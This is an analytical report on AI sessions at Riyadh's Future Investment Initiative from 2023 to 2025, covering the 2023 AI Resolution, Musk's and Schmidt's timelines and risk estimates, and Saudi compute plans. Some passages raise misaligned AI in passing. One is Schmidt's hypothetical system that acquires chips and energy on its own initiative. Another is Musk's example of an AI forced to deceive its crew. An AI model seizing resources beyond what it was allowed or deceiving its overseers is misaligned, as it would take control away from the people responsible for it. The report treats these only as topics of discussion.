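# AI discussions with technology leaders at the Future Investment Initiative in Riyadh, 2023 to 2025

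## The Riyadh conference and its 2023 resolution on AI risk

The Future Investment Initiative (FII) is an annual investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund, launched it in 2017. The FII Institute, a non-profit foundation with a small investment arm, now runs it. *Saudi Arabia postpones its 'Davos in the Desert' conference after attacks* (Azhari, Maccioni et al., 2026) describes a state-backed event at which the kingdom presents its investment plans, hoping to attract the billions of dollars it needs to move its economy from oil and gas towards tourism, sport and technology. The heads of JPMorgan Chase, BlackRock and Blackstone stayed away in 2018 after the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, but sat on the opening panel in 2023.

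Yasir Al-Rumayyan is both governor of the PIF and chairman of the FII Institute, which ties the conference to the fund's money. He was also chairman of Aramco, the state oil company, from 2019 through all three conferences. AI executives who spoke in Riyadh were therefore guests of a man with hundreds of billions of dollars to invest, and they addressed a hall full of other investors. This is a reason to check the speeches, though it does not make them false.

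The seventh edition of the Future Investment Initiative (FII7) ran from 24 to 26 October 2023 under the theme "The New Compass", with 510 speakers in 241 sessions by the institute's count. The eighth (FII8) ran from 29 to 31 October 2024 under the theme "Infinite Horizons". The ninth (FII9) ran from 27 to 30 October 2025 under the theme "The Key to Prosperity", and the institute counted 650 speakers and 246 panels and discussions. The institute valued the announced deals at $19 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2025.

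A few terms recur in the AI sessions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, though speakers use the term in different senses. Superintelligence, which some speakers call artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than any human. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. A misaligned system pursues something else, which matters more as the system becomes more capable. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models.

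### An edited record

After an edition, the FII Institute publishes an executive report, its own summary with selected quotations. The rest of the record consists of programmes, session videos and news reports. The executive reports are convenient but unreliable on detail. They cover a whole panel in a page or less and give many speakers only a sentence or two. The *FII9 Executive Report* (2025) gives the Colombian president Gustavo Petro's name as "Gustavo Pedro". Its account of a panel with the head of HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, mentions the kingdom's "human data centers", almost certainly because somebody misheard the company's name.

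The attendance figures are also inconsistent. The FII Institute's *FII7 Executive Report* (2023) gives "more than 6,000" attendees on one page and over 7,450 registered attendees on another, a gap that no-shows could explain. For 2025 the headline number is 10,200 attendees. Richard Attias, the institute's chief executive in 2023 and acting chief executive in 2025, wrote in his foreword to the later report of more than 9,000 "delegates, members and partners", and told the audience that the hall held 10,000 delegates and 2,000 members. The differences matter little. These are the host's promotional numbers, and nobody seems to have reconciled them.

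The larger problem is that the institute chose which remarks to print. On 27 October 2025 it also held a day of invitation-only sessions in what it called "a confidential setting". The absence of a remark from an executive report is therefore weak evidence that nobody made it.

### The AI Resolution

On the first day of the 2023 conference, Attias launched three "resolutions", one of them on AI. He appeared with Mohamed Alabbar, founder of the property company Emaar, and Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology prize competitions. The FII Institute's *AI Resolution* (2023) is only a few pages long and surprisingly blunt for an investment conference.

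The institute argued that more computing power, more data, cheaper training, a surge of capital and wider access to advanced models had together lowered the barrier to entry. This would speed adoption and also help people who want to cause global disruption. It listed misinformation, cyber-attacks, political and financial disruption and the creation of bioweapons as risks for the next five years, and judged that few if any had an adequate response plan that political and corporate leaders had agreed on.

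The institute's medium-term risks began with jobs and the structure of society, followed by AGI, which "many leading experts expect within the next 5-15 years", or between late 2028 and late 2038. The institute warned that AGI misaligned with human needs could create existential risks for mankind, as could the superintelligence it expected to follow. It did not name the experts or define AGI, so the forecast is hard to check even once that period begins.

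The institute wrote that "most" consider all these risks likely, leaving only the questions of how severe the impact will be and how well prepared the world is. It cited no survey, and the claim goes further than the rest of the text can support. The statement was safe enough for misinformation and cyber-attacks in 2023, but it was much too strong for an existential catastrophe, whose likelihood was and still is the main dispute in the field.

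The demands on governments were detailed:

- Make every AI company disclose how it is carrying out alignment, and reserve public AI funding and contracts for companies with a demonstrated plan.
- Make developers assess their models comprehensively before release and publish the results, including how they train the models.
- Agree with industry and other countries on prerequisites for releasing a model, and support early-warning systems that track the risks of models already in use.
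- Spend more on alignment research and on new kinds of AI that are safe by design, such as "provable AI", where engineers could prove mathematically that a system stays within set limits.

The institute also wanted retraining and safety nets for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and a new international regime for AI with proper representation for emerging markets. As a Saudi host, it had its own reasons to press for that representation.

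Companies were to write alignment plans, supply tools for recognising AI-generated content with each new model, report failures and secure their most advanced facilities. The most demanding item was a "safety-level based approach" to future systems. Under such an approach, a developer sorts systems by how dangerous they could be and applies stricter procedures at each higher level. The institute added "conditional slowdown when necessary", which presumably means that a developer who cannot yet meet the next level's procedures should hold back. It did not define the levels or say what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide.

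The resolution next said that investors, including venture capital, private equity, family offices and other funders, should finance only AI companies with "proven AI-Alignment policies in place". This demand suited the people in the hall best. The institute conceded that companies were under tremendous competitive pressure to build the most powerful models they could and release them fast. Investors have some control over that pressure because they decide which companies have the money to compete. But nearly all investors would have to take part, since a company that one fund turns away can go to another. No fund willing to turn companies away has signed the resolution.

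It is also unclear what would count as proof. A fund can easily check that a company has a written alignment policy, but whether the policy would work on a very capable system is a research question. By asking governments for more research money, the institute in effect admitted that the methods were not ready.

The institute itself made two promises that an outsider could check. It would set up an "FII AI Coalition" of investors, corporations, government leaders and academics to discuss alignment, and carry the coalition's findings to international efforts "over the coming months". It would also fund only companies that had demonstrated a full commitment to alignment and had a plan for achieving it. This second promise was looser than what the institute asked of other investors, who were to insist on policies already in place, not just a plan. It also covered very little money, since Attias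 put the investment arm's total at the time at more than $6 million, spread over several start-ups. The resolution contains no commitment by the PIF, where such a rule would have had more effect.

It is unclear who wrote the resolution, as no author's name appears on it. Diamandis told the audience that it followed a phone call he had made to Attias, so he is the most likely source of the idea, though not necessarily of the wording. The FII Institute gave two versions of how the resolution came about in its 2023 executive report. In one chapter, the three men launch it on the first day; in another, delegates agree to it at the AI Summit, a group of sessions on the third day. There is no account of a vote or of any argument over the text.

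### What speakers said about AI in 2023

Al-Rumayyan's opening remarks were much more optimistic than the resolution. He called the rise of AI "one of the most significant driving forces in the world" and said it could make societies more inclusive and development more sustainable if people harness it for good. Like the resolution, he called for international cooperation on regulation. On the opening panel he described ChatGPT and its rivals as the tip of the iceberg, urged responsible development, and looked to bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank to work together. His published remarks don't mention AGI, misalignment or existential risk, though they are selected quotations and he may have said more. The institute evidently saw no need to show its chairman endorsing the bleakest part of a resolution it had just issued. Its short description of the resolution, in the same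 report, is about balancing safety against the danger of missing out on innovation.

Diamandis chaired the main AI panel. The panelists were Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, a company known for its image generator; Michael Kratsios, a managing director at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers; and Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister. Ingabire came closest to the concerns in the resolution. She told the panel that she did not trust the models companies were building at the time, but believed that models "really aligned with human values" were possible.

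Mostaque's answer was open-source development, which he described as "by the people, for the people". This is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which lists wider access to advanced models among the things that put dangerous tools within reach of malevolent users. Open release does address a different worry, that a few companies will control the technology and nobody outside them can inspect it. Ingabire's distrust could have been about misuse or corporate control, but the published summary is too short to tell.

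Mostaque also predicted that within two years everyone would have a doctor and a personal teacher in their pocket. Taken literally, the forecast failed, because about two billion people still had no internet connection in October 2025. It was much closer as a claim about what a chatbot on a phone would be able to offer. Kratsios took a relaxed view of regulation. He argued that rules for cars had evolved along with the car, and that regulators would need to be similarly nimble with AI.

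Elsewhere at the conference, speakers talked mostly about money and work. Laurence Moroney, who promoted AI to developers for Google, thought people fundamentally misunderstood generative AI, and that this had caused "fear, uncertainty and doubt". Antonio Gracias of Valor Equity Partners called the market a bubble. He was not investing in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, because the companies had little protection from competitors, needed enormous capital and might be hurt by regulation. Antoine Blondeau of Alpha Intelligence Capital described a customer-support team of 1,200 whose response time on one kind of request fell from seven minutes to under three and a half after it adopted generative AI. Magda Wierzycka, who runs the South African investment firm Sygnia, feared that AI would hurt her country more than the Global North because white-collar jobs made up a tenth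 of its tax base.

The resolution called on investors to make alignment a condition of funding, but none of the investors quoted in the 2023 executive report gave a company's alignment policy as a reason to invest or hold back. These quotes are a small, edited sample. The report also quoted no one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, three of the companies most likely to build the systems that the resolution warned about.

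### The coalition, the pledge and SAGE

The 2023 executive report does not mention the coalition, even though the institute had announced it at the same conference. The resolution has no date for a first meeting and no list of members. Neither document shows whether the coalition ever met or whether the funding pledge changed any investments.

The start-up contest at the 2025 conference gives a faint hint of the institute's priorities two years after the resolution. The five finalists, chosen from 576 applicants, included a developer of AI for drug discovery, a maker of AI chips and a company building robots with what the FII Institute called "human-like learning and decision-making". The write-up focuses on what the products can do and doesn't mention alignment plans. But a pitching contest is not an investment, so this does not show that the institute broke its pledge.

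By then it had a new AI project, the Sovereign AI Governance Engine (SAGE), which Mostaque, now head of a company called Intelligent Internet, announced on 28 October 2025. SAGE is meant to let a government simulate the social and economic effects of a policy before adopting it. Several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) would work on the problem together, in the country's languages and on computing hardware under its control. Mostaque insisted that the system had to be open-source. Diamandis presented it as Saudi Arabia's gift to the world, and he, not Mostaque, promised that it would be "fully up and operational" by the tenth edition.

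The FII Institute (2025) wrote in its press release that it had "launched" SAGE that day, but the release's timetable shows that there was nothing yet to use. An alpha version, or early test release, was due at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025, followed by training sessions and a full public launch at the conference's tenth edition in 2026.

Web and news searches turned up no evidence that the alpha version appeared in Johannesburg or that SAGE has launched publicly. The developer, Intelligent Internet, lists SAGE on its *Augmented Intelligence* page as a "framework" for policy simulation, alongside several products that have release notes or benchmark scores. In May 2026, the index of the company's *The Blog* mentioned SAGE once, in an announcement-day post about another product. Later entries cover a new release of the company's general-purpose agent, a video-making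 tool and some physics papers.

The tenth edition has not happened either. The organisers postponed it in October 2026, after Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia, and Arab News' *Future Investment Initiative sets new dates for postponed 10th edition* (2026) gives the new dates as 25 to 28 October 2027. Diamandis tied his promise to the edition, so he has until then to keep it. The institute's press release also specified 2026, which was nearly over by early December.

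## What Musk and other speakers said about AI timelines and dangers, 2024 and 2025

Diamandis also conducted the main AI interview of the 2024 conference, a 22-minute conversation on 29 October with Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Musk appeared by video link from the United States. New Atlas' *Elon Musk* gives his main answers with timestamps from the session video, so it is a better guide to his wording than the host's summary.

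### Musk's forecasts

Musk said that AI was "getting 10 times better per year", although he admitted that this was hard to quantify. Four years at that rate would make it 10,000 times better, and he thought the figure might be 100,000. It isn't clear what he meant by "better". A test score can't rise tenfold a year for long, because it stops at 100%, but the compute behind a model can. In a March 2024 conversation on Diamandis's podcast, Musk based his forecasts on AI compute growing about a hundredfold a year (summarised in Moonshots, *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*, 2024).

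Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the conference's AI panel that OpenAI's models had improved more between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Moonshots (2024), a machine-made summary of the recording. Ten times the compute does not make a model ten times as capable in any obvious sense, and the smaller improvement may be a sign of diminishing returns. But GPT-3.5 came about three years after GPT-2, and GPT-4 followed much more quickly.

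Musk next predicted that AI would match any human at any task "possibly within the next year or two", which means by October 2026 at the latest. He said matching all humans combined would take about three more years, so until 2028 or 2029. He didn't explain the three-year gap. One possible argument is that a company can run many copies of a system that equals one person, so the later date depends mostly on how soon data centres have enough chips and electricity.

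Musk thought AI was "most likely to be great", with a chance of perhaps 10 to 20% that it "goes bad". He also called it a significant existential threat, and probably the most significant one in the near term. The FII Institute's *FII8 Executive Report* (2024) omits the 10 to 20% figure and the words "existential threat". It instead has Musk conceding that the chance of a bad outcome isn't zero and hoping that AI will be 80 to 90% "successful and safe to deploy".

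Musk gave no derivation for the percentage. He also did not define "goes bad" or give a period, and his other estimates make the number harder to interpret:

- In March 2024 he told Diamandis's Abundance Summit that there was "some chance that it will end humanity", and put it at 10 to 20%. IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* notes that he did not explain his reasoning then either.
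- In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity. Musk answered 20%, "maybe 10 per cent", within five to ten years, as Damian Reilly reported in The Spectator.
- In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gave his figure as around 20%.

Musk's number hardly changed, even though the outcome and period it referred to did. This is odd, because AI going bad in some way at some time should be more likely than AI killing everyone within ten years. His figure is probably best read as "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore". Other people's estimates can be unclear too. Axios points out that some people who give such odds mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at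 more than 10% (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). This estimate may be no better founded than Musk's, but it is clearer because it specifies both the outcome and the period.

### "Maximally truth-seeking" AI

Musk's remedy was to build AI that is "maximally truth-seeking", and the FII Institute gave this as his reason for founding xAI. He complained that models trained in the San Francisco Bay Area had absorbed a "woke, nihilistic philosophy" from the people around them. Nukta's *Elon musk warns Saudis of dangers of 'woke' AI* reports his example of a model that had rated misgendering television star Caitlyn Jenner as more dangerous than nuclear war.

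Musk had made a fuller case in March 2024, when he advised against forcing an AI to lie. He cited the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer turns on its crew. In his reading, it does so because its makers had forced it to deceive the crew.

This argument has some merit. Engineers can't safely rely on a system that misreports what it is doing, and training a model to deceive in one setting may teach it to deceive in others. But accurate beliefs don't determine a system's goals, and it could understand people very well and still not care what happens to them. In Musk's own example, the model was wrong about which harm matters more, and no facts were in dispute. In another interview, which Cockatoo transcribed, Musk said that a truth-seeking and curious AI would "foster humanity". He seems to have offered no argument for this beyond the hope that a curious machine would find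 people interesting enough to keep.

### Robots and "universal high income"

Musk expected "at least 10 billion humanoid robots" by 2040, more than one for every person. He said each would cost $20,000 to $25,000, a price that Arab News' *Elon Musk* (2024) confirms. Together they would cost $200 trillion to $250 trillion, or about two years of world economic output at 2024 levels. Factories would have to make an average of more than 600 million robots a year from 2025, compared with the roughly 90 million motor vehicles the world makes each year. Musk may have misjudged the time available, as he described 2040 as "going on 25 years" away when it was 16.

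With that many robots, he argued, goods and services would cost very little to produce and anyone could have whatever they wanted. People would receive a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. He had already used the phrase in November 2023 in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*). In Riyadh he said this future depended on AI taking "the good path", but in the published quotations he doesn't explain who would pay the income or how. By January 2026 he was warning that it could come with social unrest, according to Fortune (2026).

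### The AI panel of 2024

The conference's Board of Changemakers on AI also met on 29 October, according to Moonshots' *The Future of AI* (2024). Diamandis chaired it, and each of the seven executives had only about six minutes.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the most specific forecast. In the FII Institute's report, he expected that "within about five years" a single AI could conceivably combine expertise from every field and be "effectively smarter than any human", which he called AGI. He added that nobody knows what will happen when such an AI exists, and that he believed humanity was not ready.

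In the Moonshots summary, Schmidt gives a later date, predicting that one system will reach 80 to 90% of an expert's ability in every field in six to eight years, or roughly 2030 to 2032. This longer range is probably closer to what he said, because it comes from the recording and includes a detailed threshold. The host's editors may have combined two forecasts. Their report also mentions AI "savants", assistants that each specialise in one field, and Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 Schmidt predicted savants in every field within five years. That would be a much smaller advance than one system mastering all fields.

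Schmidt worried more about the spread of mid-sized models than about a single giant one, and biology was the use that worried him most. As a rough rule, he thought models that cost less than $100 million to train were "probably not dangerous". A rule like this goes out of date quickly because training gets cheaper, as the 2023 resolution had warned, and equally capable models then fall below the limit.

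Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google, rejected the choice between AI for good and AI for profit. She argued that without spending on protection against the downside, "we will never enjoy the upside", and she wanted companies to work constructively with regulators and build their own protective systems. Her position was more practical than Musk's percentage, but also comfortable for Google. She named no risk that would justify delaying a product, and the report gives no figure for Google's spending on protection.

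Jay Puri, who runs worldwide field operations at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said that people would have to get used to "digital humans working alongside us", and in many places robots too. He said AI systems had learned to reason and solve complex problems in the two years since ChatGPT's release. The published account of his remarks does not mention the people these machines might replace.

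Outside the panel, Antonio Gracias, the investor who had called the AI market a bubble in 2023, compared AI to nuclear weapons. He hoped for a global regime in which developers teach models to cooperate instead of compete. AGBI's *Leaders all agree* quotes him warning of a "Terminator future" if countries weaponised their models and taught them to hurt people. His concern differed from Musk's in that he feared machines that do what governments have trained them to do.

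### Who gets the abundance

Dan Schulman, vice chairman of the investment firm Valor Capital Group, expected AGI in three to five years and thought unemployment could then reach 15 to 20%. He said 80% of customer-service staff "will go away", along with half of legal teams, half of bank analysts and all basic software programming. He also said governments would collect less tax and provide fewer services, and he wondered whether there would be enough work for a five-day week.

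The job losses he listed are not enough to calculate his unemployment figure, which also depends on what share of all workers do these jobs and how quickly they find other work. AGBI quotes him as calling it "a potential scenario", and he gave no year for it, so it is more a warning than a forecast.

Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University, said that "If Elon Musk is right", then "wages will plummet for most people". The FII Institute left out the condition and presented the prediction as a different view from Musk's. Sachs assumed Musk was right about what AI would be able to do, but drew a different conclusion about who would benefit.

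Sachs presumably reasoned that if a machine can do any job, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. Goods may become very cheap, as Musk expects, but people who live on wages will have less to buy them with, and the income from production will go to whoever owns the machines. The high income Musk predicted for everyone would then have to come from a government or from the owners. The two forecasts are therefore compatible, since wages could collapse and everyone could still be rich if somebody arranged the transfers. Musk treated that as the most likely outcome, while Sachs expected "shocking inequalities".

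Sachs also said that Musk, then worth $280 billion, would be worth "some trillions" and that most other people would be worth very little. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's wealth passed $1.1 trillion in June 2026, when SpaceX shares began trading. Sachs was right that Musk's wealth would grow, but a rise in one company's shares is not evidence about other people's wages. Musk replied "Yeah, pretty much" when Diamandis asked him whether money would lose value just as he was becoming a multi-trillionaire.

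### Schmidt and Li on superintelligence

In October 2025 Diamandis asked Schmidt and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who heads World Labs, similar questions. Schmidt is an investor in World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces. The FII Institute tidied some of the quotations it printed, but their substance matches an automatic transcript of the session from Moonshots (2025).

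Schmidt defined AGI as human-level intelligence, and superintelligence as intelligence equal to or greater than everyone's combined. He described a "San Francisco consensus" that superintelligence was three to four years away, but said he expected it to take longer. He said "we probably need another algorithmic breakthrough" to get there.

This is consistent with his 2024 date, which was for AGI. He could expect one system to match experts in every field by 2032 and still think that surpassing all of humanity together requires a new idea. He also didn't think the idea was necessarily far off. In July 2025 he had expected superintelligence "within 10 years", according to another transcript from Moonshots (2025).

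His technical term for the missing ability was "non-stationarity of objectives". In a transcript on Coconote, a speaker whose wording closely matches Schmidt's explains the term as "The rules keep changing." Developers train a system against an objective, a fixed target that determines which answers earn a good score. A delivery company might train a system to find the shortest route between its warehouse and 50 shops. The system may become better at this than any dispatcher, but a good dispatcher might notice that the warehouse is in the wrong town and stop working on routes altogether. The dispatcher has changed the objective while working on the problem, and a system that can only improve its score on the old one won't do that.

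Schmidt gave the example of whether a computer with all the knowledge that existed in 1902 could invent relativity, and said that today's systems could not. Creative people often notice that a mechanism from one field solves a problem in another, and he thought that finding such links by brute force would take far too much computing. He also said that a mathematician can use one proof as the basis for the next, but current systems had trouble using their own reasoning as input.

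Li was wary of the word superintelligence. She said AI began with Alan Turing's question about thinking machines, and researchers have been testing the boundary of what intelligence means ever since. Some of today's AI is already better than any human at tasks such as translating between dozens of languages, calculating quickly or knowing facts from many fields. But she doubted that an AI given all the data on the movements of the stars and planets could deduce Newton's laws, because that takes creativity and abstraction. On this view, there is no single threshold that AI crosses on a certain date. She also thought human-level dexterity in robots was a long way off, which counts against Musk's prediction of 10 billion robots.

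Diamandis suggested that AI could "solve everything" within five years. Schmidt thought rapid progress was likely, especially in mathematics and software, where a system can check its own answers and do more. Li disagreed that AI would solve all the fundamental problems of mathematics, physics and chemistry by then, partly because people keep finding new ones. They agreed to settle a bet at the fourteenth edition, which will now fall in 2031 at the earliest.

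On the economy, Schmidt told Diamandis that there might be "a flaw in the argument" for abundance, because technologies with network effects, which become more valuable as more people use them, tend to reward a few winners. He hoped the gains would be even but expected them to go mainly to early adopters, well-run countries and perhaps owners of capital, and he worried that much of Africa would fall further behind. Smith (2025) also reported his scepticism in *Davos in the Desert*. Diamandis answered that AI would make excellent medical care free to anyone with a smartphone. Li accepted that AI would spread such services widely, but said that higher productivity doesn't necessarily bring shared prosperity.

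The host titled the session "Can superintelligence save or harm humanity?", but the speakers said little about harm. Li asked for human dignity and agency to stay at the centre of all the work, and dismissed the idea that humanity would wipe itself out. Schmidt imagined a system concluding that it needed more chips or energy and designing them itself. He called this science fiction and "a great moment to see". This scenario would alarm many alignment researchers, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources, including ones that people need.

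### How the forecasts have fared

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 29 October 2024 | AI can do anything a human can, "possibly" | October 2025 to October 2026 |
| Elon Musk | 29 October 2024 | AI matches all humans combined | 2028 or 2029 |
| Dan Schulman | October 2024 | AGI | Late 2027 to late 2029 |
| Eric Schmidt | 29 October 2024 | AGI: one system with expertise in every field | About 2029 (FII Institute) or 2030 to 2032 (Moonshots) |
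| Eric Schmidt | October 2025 | Superintelligence, later than the "San Francisco consensus" | After 2028 or 2029, no end date |
| Elon Musk | 29 October 2024 | At least 10 billion humanoid robots | 2040 |

Schulman's range starts about a year earlier than the range in the 2023 resolution. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank told the 2024 conference that superintelligence would arrive in 2035. Musk's first forecast is the only one whose date has passed.

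This prediction failed. Musk had also given even odds, in March 2024, that AI would be better than any individual human by the end of 2025. In January 2026, according to Moonshots' *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline, US vs China, Job Markets, Clean Energy* (2026), he was predicting AGI by 2026, so he evidently didn't think it had arrived. Axios still treated AGI as a future event in September 2026, a month before the prediction's deadline, and nothing suggests that it arrived in the remaining weeks.

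Musk hedged slightly by saying "possibly". In Riyadh he also admitted to being "often optimistic on timing", as New Atlas quotes him, but complained that the press reports when he is late and not when he is early. His examples of finishing early were two factories and xAI's computing cluster. Those were construction projects, and his companies already knew what to build, whereas nobody had a similar plan for a machine that can do anything a human can.

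Musk had imagined AI surpassing one person and then, three years later, everyone. But if Li is right that a system can be far ahead of people at some things and well behind at others, it won't be able to do "anything" until its weakest skill catches up, and by then it may already have surpassed everyone at many other things.

The dates Schmidt predicted are still years away. By March 2026 he expected AI to start improving itself within two to three years, according to Moonshots' *Eric Schmidt* (2026). If that happens, the systems might find the algorithm he thought was missing.

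## Computing power and Saudi Arabia's AI plans, 2024 and 2025

Few of the people in Riyadh who predicted when advanced AI would arrive said how much computing power it would need. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, gave an estimate in an interview with CNN's Richard Quest on 29 October 2024.

### Son's forecast

Son defined AGI as AI equal to a human brain and superintelligence as AI 10,000 times smarter, which he expected in 2035. According to the FII Institute, he said generative AI would need $9 trillion of cumulative investment, and superintelligence would need 400 gigawatts of data centre power and 200 million chips. The published accounts don't explain how to measure "10,000 times smarter" or why that level would need 200 million chips.

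If these figures all describe the same build-out, they come to $45,000 and 2 kilowatts per chip. That was plausible in 2024, though the cost was a little low. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip at the time, cost roughly $30,000 and drew 0.7 kilowatts. That left about $15,000 and 1.3 kilowatts for each chip's share of the servers, networking, cooling and buildings.

Newer Saudi figures suggest Son's power estimate was too low. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) equates 84 megawatts with about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 200 million chips would need about 620 gigawatts. But each newer chip also does far more computation, so fewer would be needed for the same total.

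His cost estimate of $22.5 million per megawatt looks better. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Martin (2026) in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* that a data centre costs $11 million to $12 million per megawatt. This figure apparently excludes the chips. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that a loan HUMAIN took out in November 2026 provides about $11.7 million per megawatt for chips. Together these come to about $23 million per megawatt. The true cost is probably higher, since the loan may cover only part of the chips' price.

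Son reportedly added that 400 gigawatts is "bigger than the total US electricity supply". This is wrong whether supply means average generation or installed capacity. According to the US Energy Information Administration, large American power plants generated about 4,180 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of 477 gigawatts. Their installed capacity was higher, at about 1,190 gigawatts, because most plants run below their maximum for much of the year. Son's figure is therefore 84% of average generation and a third of capacity. He may have been thinking of average generation and rounding, or the host's editors may have misreported the comparison.

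The National's *'There is 20 per cent chance AI goes bad'* reports that Son thought the investment was reasonable because it would bring in about $4 trillion of net income a year. At that rate it would pay for itself in a little over two years. The two accounts differ on what a further figure of 5% refers to. The FII Institute's account says AI would raise world GDP by 5% or more, while The National's says the investment itself would equal about 5% of GDP in ten years. In either version the profit is the weak point, because AI companies that compete with each other may have to pass most of the gains on to their customers.

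Richard Socher, who runs the AI search company you.com, gave another 2024 panel a reason to expect high demand even if AI becomes more efficient. Better steam engines each needed less coal, he said, but people used them so widely that coal consumption rose. The same can happen with AI, but only if use grows faster than efficiency.

Son had a large financial stake in AI. SoftBank controls the chip designer Arm, and the PIF had committed $45 billion to SoftBank's first Vision Fund, a technology investment fund. He called Nvidia undervalued and said he was saving up for his "next big move". He also warned that superintelligence without regulation "could be super dangerous". The warning appears in The National's report but not in the host's summary.

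### Two winners and a possible third

At the 2024 conference, Schmidt gave a separate talk on the geopolitics of AI. He thought the American system had an advantage because investors there will pay for $10 billion of hardware "without necessarily any clue" how it will make money. He called this "sort of a gift from God". He expected both the United States and China to be "clear winners" but was less sure about the other 195 or so countries.

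He also asked the audience to imagine that China developed superintelligence first, encoded it with Chinese values and saw it become the global norm. This is hard to reconcile with there being two winners, because if the first country to build superintelligence can set the norm for everyone, it isn't clear what the second has won. Perhaps he expected both to profit from ordinary AI and thought of superintelligence as a separate race.

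Schmidt told his hosts that Saudi Arabia could become "one of the big winners" if it spent its money "wisely and quickly". This prediction is very hard to refute, because if the country failed, anyone could say it had spent unwisely or too slowly.

Musk, by contrast, expected every country to have its own AI clusters, and compared them to electricity or "having an airline". The airline may be the better comparison. Many countries have one, but some lose money, and most buy their large aircraft from Boeing or Airbus. A country with its own cluster is likely to depend on Nvidia in a similar way.

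### The compute sessions of 2025

By the next conference the kingdom had a company, HUMAIN, to carry out these plans. The PIF launched it in May 2025, when Donald Trump visited Riyadh with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, AMD and Tesla (Goldman, *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future*, 2025). HUMAIN was a strategic partner of the FII Institute for the 2025 conference (GCC Business News, *HUMAIN, FII Institute partner to advance global AI leadership*, 2025). Attias told CNBC that 52% of that year's speakers came from the technology industry (Arab News, *FII9 a ‘turning point’ as tech and global leaders converge in Riyadh*, 2025).

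Amin wanted Saudi Arabia to become the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure, after the United States and China. He offered customers "abundant land, cheap and reliable energy, and strong connectivity", and said that the company's data centres already served 150 countries and that only 5% of their traffic came from inside the kingdom. These figures show that foreigners are willing to use Saudi data centres, but not how large the centres are.

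Semafor's *Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025) reported that HUMAIN was aiming for 6 gigawatts by 2034, and Fortune (2025) reported a goal of 6% of the world's AI computing power by the same year. Together, these targets imply a world total of about 100 gigawatts. Son expected AI to need four times as much by 2035. If he is right, HUMAIN could reach 6 gigawatts and still have only about 1.5% of the world total.

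Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company was "very compute constrained" and would release more features if it had more compute. This is credible, though a company that gives much of its product away will nearly always be short of compute. She also called Saudi Arabia an "exciting environment for data centers", but she had good reason to praise the country because OpenAI needed both cheap data centres and investors.

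Jonathan Ross, the founder of the AI chip company Groq, called compute the "fourth civilization-level resource". The FII Institute's executive report lists the first three as materials, energy and data, but the institute's *FII9 Day 2* (2025) reports that he named stone, iron and oil. Ross said a country with the best researchers but no compute would struggle to catch up. Vimal Kapur, who runs the industrial company Honeywell, disagreed that hardware would decide who won and thought the winners would be those who got the most people to use AI.

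Several other speakers made claims that suited their businesses:

- Philip Guido, AMD's chief commercial officer, said that no single company would be able to meet all the demand for AI chips. AMD competes with Nvidia, which had most of the market.
- Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, said that AI was changing phones and personal computers as well as data centres. Qualcomm is best known for phone chips.
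- Mike Sicilia, Oracle's chief executive, thought the kingdom was "well-positioned" to sell AI services to the world. Oracle sells cloud computing there.
- Ruth Porat of Alphabet and Google called AI a more profound innovation than the internet because it amplifies human creativity.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, worked for the government that decided who could buy the chips. He probably said that AI needs data centres and energy and that "it's all about build, baby, build". The FII Institute printed this on a page of portraits without clearly showing who said what, but the speaker attributed the slogan to "the President", which fits Krishnan best.

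### Data centre embassies

It is also unclear who made a remark about a "data center embassy", an idea the speaker was excited to have heard about in Riyadh the day before. It was almost certainly Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, because the other quotations on the page are about bonds, the dollar, Bahrain, investment treaties and Saudi growth. Gomez told the conference that the infrastructure for training AI was "extremely constrained", and he stressed data sovereignty, a country's control over its own data.

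A data centre embassy would let a foreign government keep its data and AI systems in Saudi Arabia under that government's own law. The Saudi authorities would agree not to enter the building or demand the data, much as they agree not to enter an embassy. Estonia already keeps backup copies of government records in Luxembourg on similar terms. The idea appeals to Saudi Arabia because it could sell electricity and space to governments that would not accept Saudi jurisdiction over their data.

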